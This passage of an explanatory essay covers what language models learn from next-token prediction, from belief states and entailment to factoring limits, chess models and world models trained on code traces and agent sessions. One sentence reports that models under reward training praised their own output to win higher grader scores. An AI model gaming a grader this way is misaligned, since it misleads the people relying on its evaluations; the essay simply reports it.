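Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. It predicted the verdicts of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated. A reviewer's verdict is among the easiest hidden facts to infer because it affects nearly every sentence of the review.

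These results qualify the claim that a model learns only the sum. Two situations can imply the same next token but different later ones, so a model that has to predict well at every position benefits from tracking which situations remain possible. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) uses this to explain why the probabilities of these situations can be found in the internal activity of trained transformers. *I Predict Therefore I Am* derives a related result, that under stated conditions the log probabilities of hidden concepts given the text approximately account for the representations a model learns. However, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token prediction does not guarantee a complete summary of this kind at the point where the network produces its output. The theorem shows that a predictor without the summary exists, but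 not that trained models usually lack one.

A model can track hidden states perfectly without tracking the author's actual circumstances. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* is about the states of a minimal generator, which is the simplest hidden process that would produce the same text. For the one-word diary, the minimal generator is a biased coin, which has no state for the weather or the window.

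A model can also fail to use information that the text does contain. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, trained models on transcripts of a text adventure game, where the situation is a set of facts such as which doors are locked. Adding written descriptions of the situation to 500 training examples reduced incoherent moves by 4%, and helped about as much as adding 9,000 sentences of plain text. Where descriptions were missing, the researchers inferred them from both earlier and later parts of the transcript, since a later event often shows what was true earlier. Their models were small by current standards, but the experiment still separates failures of inference, which better training can repair, from ignorance of facts that the text leaves out and training cannot supply.

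### What sentences reveal about meaning

Averaging over speakers' possible beliefs preserves some facts because they hold in every situation. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) treat each speaker as having a hidden belief state and define a text's probability as its average over those states. They ask whether these averages alone are enough to tell that one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is.

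The argument begins with speakers who are equally likely to say any sentence they believe. Someone who has just said "It is pouring" must also believe "It is raining", and is exactly as likely to add it as to repeat "It is pouring". The reverse fails, because someone who says "It is raining" may be watching drizzle, and would then never add "It is pouring". So sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$.

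Their main theorem is about more realistic speakers, whom they call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against how much effort it costs. With $\$$ marking the end of a text, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

A sentence $y$ that follows from what the speaker has already said tells the listener nothing new, so how often the speaker adds it instead of stopping depends only on how much effort it takes to say. The same is true when the speaker says $y$ twice.

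The theorem assumes a model with exactly the right probabilities, and speakers whose listeners absorb everything the first time they hear it. If the probabilities were estimated by counting, testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of the training set for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. Merrill and colleagues also prove more broadly, without the Gricean assumption, that any relation between the meanings of sentences is recoverable in principle, provided that every difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. But this proof gives no method for recovering the relation.

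Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the Gricean test to real language models. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, but in the wrong direction, because entailed sentences were *more* likely to follow than the theory allows. The researchers had been wrong about what speakers want, and people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while a Gricean speaker would produce fewer than one in 10,000. The models had picked up something about meaning, but the researchers needed pairs that people had already labelled to find out whether a high or low score indicated entailment.

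Recovering what a speaker meant on a particular occasion is a different problem, and here there is a firm limit. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, a paper from August, consider a speaker who has a meaning $M$ in mind, in a context $C$, and produces an utterance $U$. They split the uncertainty about the meaning just as we split the entropy of the next token:

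$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first term is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, which they assume is usually small. The second is what only the context can resolve. If there are $|M|$ possible meanings and a method recovers the right one from the utterance with probability $p$, their first theorem states that

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}$$

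where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. For example, if an utterance leaves four possible meanings equally likely, no method can be right more than 25% of the time. A second theorem gives a similar ceiling for continuous meanings, such as colours, when an answer counts as correct if it is close enough.

The theorems apply to any representation of the utterance, including that of a perfect learner with unlimited data. They assume that speaker and listener share the same context, and they cover only a single utterance, with no chance for the listener to ask what the speaker meant. Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the scene makes obvious, and did so in 20% of these lines. The highest possible accuracy in identifying the intended pronoun was calculated to be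 about 93%. Taking the pronoun from the line when it was present, and otherwise guessing "I", gave 85% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of language models did little better.

This limit comes from missing information, so a person who reads a single subtitle on paper faces it too. It also depends on how much text the reader gets. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model given the whole dialogue has that part. If we take $U$ to be the entire document so far, the theorem still holds, but only circumstances the document leaves open contribute to the limit.

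### Different aims, same words

Andreas describes writing as a chain in which beliefs and desires produce intentions, and intentions produce words. A language model trains only on the words. Many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same words, so inferring an author's aims requires an assumption about how the author turns aims into text. The reversed entailment test shows that a reasonable assumption of this kind can easily be wrong.

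Suppose two people keep weather diaries. One wants an accurate record, and the other only wants to fill the page before breakfast and finds it quickest to glance out the window. As long as the window is clear, they write the same entries. If someone boards it up, the first goes outside to look and the second writes whatever comes to mind. A model trained on their diaries up to that day has no evidence of this difference, so it gives each of them a 30% chance of writing "raining".

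## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The weather diary is hard to predict because the text leaves out the weather. Other texts leave nothing out but are still hard to predict, because working out the next token takes more skill or more computation than the writer needed. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used examples like these against a common belief, that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. (GPT is the name of a series of language models from the company OpenAI.)

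### The argument

Under log loss, a model gets no credit for a continuation that is plausible but differs from the actual text. A person writing isn't tested this way, because whatever they write is human writing.

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The writer picks the primes and multiplies them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Hashes pose a similar problem, because a hash function turns any text into a short string of digits and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the digits. Someone who publishes a hash followed by the original text only has to run a program, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the function. Producing a *realistic* page of this kind is easy by comparison, because any text will do as long as its hash comes before it.

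In other examples the writer reports what happened, while the predictor has to foresee it. The results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, and a news story records the day's events. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from 2026, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors writing up cases of a new disease they do not understand only have to note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A reader trying to predict the fever from the first half of the notes would do best with a theory of the disease.

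A theory helps only up to a point, because part of what decides tomorrow's news appears in no text the model could have read. So part of the loss is entropy, as with the diarist's weather, and greater intelligence would not remove it. The primes are a clearer example because their product determines them completely.

Yudkowsky also argues that predicting a person's mistakes requires knowledge of that person, but not being equally prone to error. An actress who knows someone well enough can guess their mistakes and make them on stage, though she may be much more capable than her character. Polished writing is also hard to predict because a person may spend an hour on a verse, while the model has a fixed number of computing steps to predict each token. In the most extreme example, someone asked for random words says three nonsense words and then "mongo". Giving "mongo" a probability of 20%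 beforehand would require understanding the speaker extraordinarily well, while the speaker only had to say it.

Yudkowsky concludes from these examples that the difficulty of the training task is not limited by the writers' ability. He also calls the task "harder than being an actual human", infers that a model is unlikely to think as people do, and describes trained models as predictors rather than imitators. The examples do not give these further claims enough support.

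### 2021, 43, 47

Suppose a file consists of lines like "2021, 43, 47". To make each line, the writer picks two different two-digit primes at random, multiplies them, and puts down the product followed by the primes, smaller one first. There are 21 two-digit primes and so 210 possible pairs. Each line therefore contains log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits of information, and this would be the same if the writer put the primes first. The order only changes where the bits fall:

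| Order | Loss on first number | Loss on second number | Loss on third number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, 47, 2021 | 4.1 bits | 3.6 bits | 0 | 7.7 bits |
| 2021, 43, 47 | 7.7 bits | 0 | 0 | 7.7 bits |

These are the average losses of an ideal predictor. If the primes come first, the product is certain once both are written, and the predictor can compute it with one multiplication. If the product comes first, the primes are also certain once it is complete, but the predictor has to find them. The simplest method is to divide 2021 by 11, 13, 17 and so on until a division leaves no remainder, which happens on the tenth try, when dividing by 43 gives 47.

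Suppose a model has learned how often each product occurs and can multiply and divide, but cannot factor. Its predictions are optimal on the file with the primes first. On the file with the product first, it can predict the smaller prime only from how often each prime occurs overall, which adds 4.1 bits and brings the total to 11.8. The extra 4.1 bits are the divergence between the model and the source. Learning to factor would remove them, even though the writer never factored anything.

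A model could also memorise all 210 lines. With longer numbers, memorising becomes impossible, and the work of factoring grows far faster than the work of multiplying. On 19 September 2026, Weis announced the factors of a 270-digit challenge number, found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). According to Eisele (*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software, which then ran for ten days and used about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor for 30 years. This was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

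RSA-896 has 896 binary digits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents had found cheaper ways in November to attack encryption keys based on 1024-bit numbers, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. On 1 December, the website *Is RSA broken?* still gave 896 bits as the public factoring record and estimated that a 2048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. A laptop can produce such a number in moments. If a line of text begins with one, followed by its prime factors, a model that cannot factor it incurs about a thousand extra bits of loss on the first prime.

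Weis's web page prints RSA-896 first and its two primes afterwards, as in Yudkowsky's example, but here its author had to factor the number. A model that trains on enough copies of the page could predict the primes from memory. This would lower its loss on those copies but would not help it with any other number.

### Strings that are easy to check and hard to continue

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a general result of this kind. An autoregressive model is one that predicts each token from the tokens before it. Instead of primes, the researchers used logical formulas such as

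$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

which is true when at least one of the first three conditions holds ($A_1$ is true, $A_2$ is false, or $A_3$ is true) and at least one of the last two does ($A_1$ is true or $A_4$ is false). Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the assignment 1101 satisfies it. Now consider every string that consists of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Checking one of these strings is quick, because it only takes substituting the values. But deciding whether a formula has *any* satisfying assignment is NP-complete. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

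The proof uses a single prediction to answer the hard question of whether a formula $\varphi$ has a solution. Given $\varphi$, we build a new formula, "$B$ is false, or $\varphi$ is true", where $B$ is a new variable listed first in the assignments. The new formula always has a solution, because $B$ can be false. But it has a solution that begins with 1, meaning $B$ is true, only if $\varphi$ has a solution. So if a model gives the right probabilities for the symbol after the new formula, the probability of 1 is above zero exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution.

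Lin and colleagues let the model's parameters take any values, as if training had used unlimited data and computing power. They require only that the model runs fast and that its number of parameters grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. They assume that NP-complete problems stay hard even for a program with a table of advice of that size, prepared in advance for each input length (NP ⊄ P/poly). Under this assumption, some distributions over strings have probabilities that are easy to compute up to a constant factor, yet no such model can match them or even give positive probability to exactly the right strings. Estimating the probabilities of possible next symbols to within a constant factor is also too hard, even for a program that can use random numbers and may sometimes fail.

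*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) obtains a related result from the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. Suppose we keep only the outputs of a fast language model that pass some quick test. For certain models and tests, no fast autoregressive model generates exactly the outputs that remain. Eisele notes that P ≠ NP is still unproved.

A writer can easily produce Lin and colleagues' strings by choosing an assignment, making up a formula that it satisfies, and printing the formula before the assignment. A model can do the same if it can write hidden symbols before the visible text. Lin and colleagues prove that such models are more powerful, and that hidden symbols after the visible text add no power. In the file of primes, a model that first writes "43, 47" as hidden symbols can then print "2021, 43, 47" using only multiplication. But if somebody else has begun a line with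 "2021", the model still has to factor that number to predict the rest.

The theorems concern the hardest formulas as their length grows without limit, so they imply little about how well a given network predicts ordinary prose. They also do not cover the primes, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete. They do make it harder to use Yudkowsky's argument as a forecast. If the lowest possible loss requires abilities that no practical model can have, that minimum is a poor guide to the abilities training will produce.

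### What the missing ceiling implies

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting text can demand more than human ability but objected to Yudkowsky's argument for this. He considered it a type error to compare the prediction task with "being a human", because being a human is not a task with a score. Human brains also predict, and predicting every signal that reaches the retina is as open-ended as predicting every word on the internet. A fair comparison has to specify how well each task must be done. People predict their surroundings well enough to live as people but could not predict text as well as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, while GPT-4 would have failed at the human task.

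Yudkowsky replied that he wrote the post to answer people who thought imitating human text could not produce anything smarter than the humans who wrote it. He agreed that the abstract comparison would be false. So the two did not disagree about whether the writers' intelligence sets a ceiling. The phrase about being a human was a mistake, or at least easy to misread, but the argument against a ceiling does not depend on it.

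Kulveit's other objection, about limited resources, matters more. Suppose "mongo" is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Raising its probability from 1/50,000 to 20% reduces the loss by 13.3 bits. Cutting a tenth of a bit from the loss on each of 133 ordinary tokens helps just as much, and probably takes far less capacity than working out what a stranger will say when asked for nonsense. Kulveit expects a model with limited capacity to favor the improvements that use the least capacity per bit. Random slips are not worth predicting at all. For habitual mistakes, the most efficient method may be to reproduce the process that causes them, which would make the model *more* like the author.

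A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than most of mathematics. But if a program trains on this game and wins a third of the time, we can't infer anything about what it has learned from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, we can't infer what a model has learned from the thousand bits of avoidable loss on a 2048-bit product, unless learning a little about factoring lowers the loss a little.

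The same discussion raised the question of whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict what people write, or *by* predicting it. For example, a model could predict the end of a news story directly, or it could write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story and use the conclusion. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people found useful. The loss function does not determine which of these happens, and the answer could change as models improve.

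Yudkowsky's examples therefore refute one argument for a ceiling on a model's ability, namely that human text can only teach human ability. We need experiments to find out how far a model actually surpasses the people who wrote its training text.

### People against models at guessing tokens

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play Shannon's guessing game on random passages of web text, using tokens instead of letters and allowing one guess per token. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same kind of text, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

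Tokens are awkward for people to predict. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. The researchers mention an earlier experiment on a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together reached 28% and the small model GPT-2 reached 36%.

Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate people's log loss. On each of 1,640 rounds, a participant saw the beginning of a passage and two candidate next tokens, one from the real text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be real. The estimated loss was again worse than GPT-2's. This result is weaker because it rests on 120 passages, participants could choose from only eleven levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Part of the difference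 probably comes from people being bad at stating probabilities.

GPT-2 wrote less coherently than nearly any adult, so a program can predict text better than people do and still write worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign the right probability to each one, using every clue, including those that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may have predicted better because they stored more general knowledge, and that their better predictions do not show they can plan. The experiment shows that models passed the human level at their training task years ago, but that alone gave them no superhuman ability at anything else people wanted from them.

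### Outplaying the players in the training data

Chess allows a more direct test, because ratings measure each player's skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They never gave the models the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program set to three strengths.

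The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how tokens are sampled. At temperature 1, the program samples with the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature approaches zero, it picks the most likely token every time. Near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

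According to the researchers, this happens because low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. A model of all three gives the best move a 60% chance and each blunder about 13%. Sampled at temperature 1, it plays as well as they do, but at a temperature near zero it finds the best move every time. If all three had preferred the *same* bad move, the low temperature would make the model play that move every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its data for a related reason, which is that the stronger players' moves varied less. They measured this variety in common positions and found that it was lower.

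They also prove that low temperature is necessary in their setting. If every player is equally likely to have produced the move in any position, an exact model's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone is equally likely to write about every subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 70% across the two subjects. If each writes nine tenths of the text on their own subject, an exact model of the pooled text is right 86% of the time on either subject (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), even at temperature 1. If both write equally about both subjects, the model is right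 70% of the time.

Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on paragraphs about an invented world, written by simulated experts with partly false beliefs. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about as many as a single expert at temperature 1. In another experiment, where each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Some questions need one fact from each of two experts, so neither expert could answer them alone. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can answer these if combining facts is simpler for it than memorising every answer.

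None of this requires the model to predict better than the text allows, whereas factoring would. The chess model beats the players it learned from because somebody changed the sampling rule, and the model of the lawyer and cryptographer beats both because it draws on each person's strengths. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. But it does refute the simplest version of the ceiling, which is that a model of many people can be no better than the best of them.

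### Mathematics after reward training

In November 2026, as Eisele reports, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. No mathematician had managed this. The proof shows that a model that starts out by predicting human text can go on to surpass people, but it doesn't show whether prediction alone would have been enough. Developers train such models further with rewards, for instance for proofs that pass a check, so a model can be rewarded for correct proofs whether or not any person would have written them.

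The factoring of RSA-896 is even further from Yudkowsky's example. Claude adapted a program that found the prime factors after ten days of computation, rather than predicting them directly from the number.

A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's post called the question of models trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", because developers had already added so many other kinds of training. To answer it, researchers would need a base model without reward training, a task that measures ability, and training text by authors of known ability. The chess and invented-world experiments meet these conditions on a small scale. Web text does not meet them, because nobody has measured its authors' ability and some of it now comes from models that had reward training.

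## Program outputs, logs and tables as records of an environment

In a blog post about a server fault, the blogger runs `wc -l access.log` and the computer prints `48213 access.log`. A language model is trained to predict both lines in the same way, but the command depends on what the blogger knows, suspects and wants, while the output depends on the program `wc` and the number of lines in the file.

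Write $h$ for the text so far, $a$ for the command (the action) and $o$ for the reply (the observation). The chain rule splits the probability of the exchange into two conditional probabilities:

$$P(a, o \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h) \, P(o \mid h, a)$$

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls $\pi(a \mid h)$ the policy and $P(o \mid h, a)$ the action-conditioned dynamics. Next-token prediction on a record of actions and observations trains a model in both, without separate networks or losses. A model that predicts the next observation from the history and the latest action is called a world model, so a language model trained on such records is partly a world model. If the model gives the blogger's command a probability of 1/20 and treats all five-digit line counts as equally likely, its loss is 4.3 bits on the command and about 16.5 bits on the reply.

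The conditional distributions the model learns depend on the order of the text. If the blogger had written "The log had 48213 lines, according to `wc -l access.log`", the model would have to predict the count first and then infer the command from its result. Zhu calls this inference inverse dynamics.

### Why the reply is not a demonstration

Behavioural cloning learns from the actions of someone who could have acted otherwise. A blogger who ran `wc -l access.log` could have typed `tail access.log` to read the last few lines, or `ls -lh` to see the file's size. But nobody chose the output of `wc -l`, which had to be 48,213 because the file had that many lines.

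Ruth might well have typed a different command, and a model would need information about her habits to predict it. But the same command, typed at the same moment, would have produced the same reply no matter who typed it or why.

A model can also choose a better command than the blogger did, as it would have by going straight to the retry loop, but it can't improve on the output of `wc`. If it predicts 7,012 lines, the sort of count the blogger was hoping for, it has made an error about the world, in this case the server, whereas an error in predicting the command is about the person who typed it.

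The command is still evidence about the file, even though typing it doesn't change the file. People tend to count the lines in a log when they suspect it is too long, so seeing the command makes a large count more probable.

### Sums, line counts and thermometers

If the blogger types `echo $((217 * 13))`, the command determines the output, which is 2821. Similarly, a list of unsorted names already on the page determines the sorted list. An ideal predictor gives the right answer a probability of one, so it has no loss. More skill would remove all the loss of a model that cannot multiply, as with the factoring examples.

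The line count depends on a file that the page does not show. As with the weather diary, the ideal prediction averages over the possible hidden situations, here the states of the server. Each state fixes the count, so all the uncertainty is about the state. Ruth's remark that something is writing very fast makes large counts more likely. Once the computer has printed 48213, most of the uncertainty is gone. If the blogger runs the command again a minute later, the ideal prediction is 48213 or somewhat more, because logs grow.

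Some changes of state don't appear in the text when they happen. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting `report.txt`. The command may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file has to produce an error. A model that only copies from earlier output would print the old contents again. Long and colleagues gave a language model an explicit record of the current state and notes compiled from past sessions. Its simulated replies were more accurate and more consistent than those of a model that had only a prompt.

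Even someone who knows the situation well can't predict measured outputs exactly. Suppose a thermometer logs the temperature every minute to a tenth of a degree, and each reading differs from the one before by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. An ideal predictor spreads its probability in a bell curve around the last reading, and its loss is about 3 bits per reading however long it trains. A model that had learned only that readings lie between −10 and 30 degrees would have a loss of about 8.6 bits per reading. Timestamps in an orderly log are also partly unpredictable. The line above makes the date and hour nearly certain, but the last digit of the seconds may be close to random.

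The blogger's post has already said that the log has 48,213 lines, about 7,000 of them normal, so the table of error counts can add up to at most roughly 41,000. The first two rows account for 40,281 errors, which leaves room for only a small number in the third. An ideal predictor should therefore assign a far higher probability to 212 than to 20,000. If the table also had a row for the total, its value could be calculated with certainty as 40,493 by adding the rows above it.

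When a model samples a line count or a temperature, the value is usually false even if the model's probabilities are right. This is one way models produce made-up tool results.

### Learning to execute programs

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small neural network to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict the number each program prints. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. The network had about 2.5 million parameters, and the meanings of digits and plus signs were not built into it. With a training schedule that mixed easy and hard examples, it learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

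The researchers measured accuracy digit by digit, always supplying the correct earlier digits. If errors were independent, a network that is right on 99% of digits would get about 90% of ten-digit answers entirely right. Still, the researchers' network had learned arithmetic from data with no author to imitate, since a script generated the programs at random and a computer produced the answers.

Language models are trained on a lot of code, but people rarely write down what each line does to a program's variables. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) ran about 300,000 Python functions on automatically generated inputs and recorded the values of the variables at each step, a record called an execution trace. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on traces from more than 1.5 million runs.

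Before this training, the model correctly predicted the next line to run 54% of the time, but the variables only 27% of the time and the whole state 10.6% of the time. Afterwards, it predicted the whole state correctly 96.3% of the time. Part of the improvement probably comes from the format, which the original model had not been trained on.

CruxEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the value a short Python function returns, is a fairer comparison. The original model scored 37.8%. It scored 49.3% after training on inputs and outputs alone, and nearly 80% after training to write out a trace before the answer. GPT-4, a much more capable general model, scored 82% by reasoning step by step, without this training. Its training data are not public, so we can't tell how many traces they include.

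### Meta's Code World Model

Later in 2025, Meta used traces on a much larger scale to train its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025). After ordinary pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, the model trained on 5 trillion more, 30% of which came from new kinds of record. These included traces of over 120 million Python functions, and 3 million sessions in which an AI agent worked on software by typing commands and reading the replies. Meta still used next-token prediction, apart from leaving a random half of those replies out of the loss, so it changed the document distribution much more than the objective.

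The team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to find out what each kind contributed. It tested them on CruxEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

| Data added to the ordinary mix | Correct outputs on CruxEval | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
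| Code changes and Python traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, Python traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The CruxEval column is the clearest evidence here of what a model learns from ordinary pretraining, because the team measured it before any post-training. A model of this size that had seen code and documents, but none of the team's traces, correctly predicted nearly half of the outputs. Adding the traces to its training data raised the score by 29 points.

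But traces did not help the model fix bugs, which depends on choosing good commands and edits. $P(o \mid h, a)$ improved greatly for short programs, while the model got no better at choosing actions. The agent sessions did help with bugs, but they contain both actions and replies, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

When the full 32-billion-parameter model wrote out traces for CruxEval, it got 97% of the intermediate states exactly right and 88% of the final outputs. When it reasoned in ordinary prose instead, it got 94% of the outputs right but used more than twice as many tokens.

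Predicting whether a program ever stops is harder in principle, because no method can answer this for every program. A finite trace also cannot show that a program runs forever. On 230 small programs, half of which never stop, the Code World Model was right about 94% of the time after reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, was equally accurate, so this ability did not require Meta's traces.

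### Where it fails

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the Code World Model's mistakes. Some occurred because a program's trace exceeded the token limit. Most others involved strings, the pieces of text that a program manipulates. Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers.

Rahmani then tested programs that apply several operations in a row. The model got all 70 cases right when the programs applied five operations to numbers, lists and other non-string data, but only 25% right when they applied five string operations. It had got the same string operations right about 95% of the time when they were tested singly, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-step programs right.

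Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but the tokenizer splits the string "a-.-.b" into tokens that don't include it. A model that has to split the string at "-." therefore cannot find the separator by matching tokens. The difficulty comes from how the tokenizer splits the program, since the computer's output is no less predictable than it would be for a list of numbers.

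The model failed on long programs for a different reason. In one test, each line of a program shuffled the values of five variables, and accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines. Usually the model had miscopied the next line of the program and then worked out the effects of the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model still had the right values after 128 lines in 90% of cases. So it could predict the effects of actions well over a long run, and most of its errors were about which action came next. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also made long runs easier by training a model to rewrite a single description of the current state at each step instead of adding to a growing history. This worked on some runs of up to 14,000 steps.

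### Terminals, searches and screens

Short Python functions are an easy case because the code contains everything that determines the output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trains models to predict replies in seven settings with much more hidden state: terminals, software repositories, calls to external tools, web searches, web pages, Android phones and desktop computers. For the last three, the reply is a text description of the screen. The training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions. Training began with next-token prediction, continued with examples of written reasoning about what would happen next, and ended with rewards for accurate predictions.

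The team's benchmark has 2,170 actions by AI agents, each with the real reply. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded every predicted reply against the real one on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy. If the agent has just written a file, the predicted contents must match exactly. Timestamps, process numbers and the version numbers of programs that were already installed only have to be plausible. This is a sensible way to grade a single guess, but it is looser than log loss. A model that always printed the same plausible process number would pass, although log loss would penalise it heavily.

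On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Qwen3.5, the model it was trained from, already scored 54.7. For a smaller pair of models, the extra training raised the score from 47.7 to 56.4. Most of the larger model's score therefore came from its earlier general training, while the smaller model gained more from the added records. Web search was the hardest setting for every model, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software repositories. Search results depend on what is on the web at that moment, which a model can't determine by reasoning about the query.

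The team also trained a general model with rewards for terminal predictions alone. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search, and the improvement outside terminals appeared within the first ten training steps. The team concludes that the model had learned general facts about how environments respond. But ten steps on terminal sessions seem too few to teach a model much about search engines. More likely, the rewards brought out knowledge the model already had, or taught it which outputs the grader scored highly. The team did find models praising their own output to get higher scores.

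Other results also suggest that general models can predict a good deal about environments before training on records. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a text-based science game with 57% accuracy, and with 73% accuracy when given three examples in the prompt. In a simulated online shop, where replies are more varied, accuracy with examples levelled off in the mid-50s percent. Training on recorded play raised accuracy substantially. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, reports about 99% accuracy for single-step, full-state prediction in the science game.

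### Predicting a measurement

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and the validation score, which measures how well the finished system does on data set aside for testing. The model received the program, a summary of the data and the time limit, but not the full data. It learned from about 497,000 earlier runs on 17 tasks.

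On new programs for the same tasks, the model's predicted score was within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time. Copying the score of the most similar program in the training data achieved 55.6%, so much of the model's success could come from knowing roughly what scores a task produces. The improvement over copying suggests that the model had also learned how the code affects the score. A general model from DeepSeek, which had no access to the earlier runs, achieved 18.6%, but this is a poor test of its ability to read code because it didn't know what scores were typical.

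The model predicted every syntax error, because these are visible in the program. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, since running time depends on the amount of data, the size of the network being trained and the number of passes over the data. Its predictions of the whole printed output matched the real output 53.3% of the time on three tasks absent from its training and 77.9% of the time on familiar tasks.

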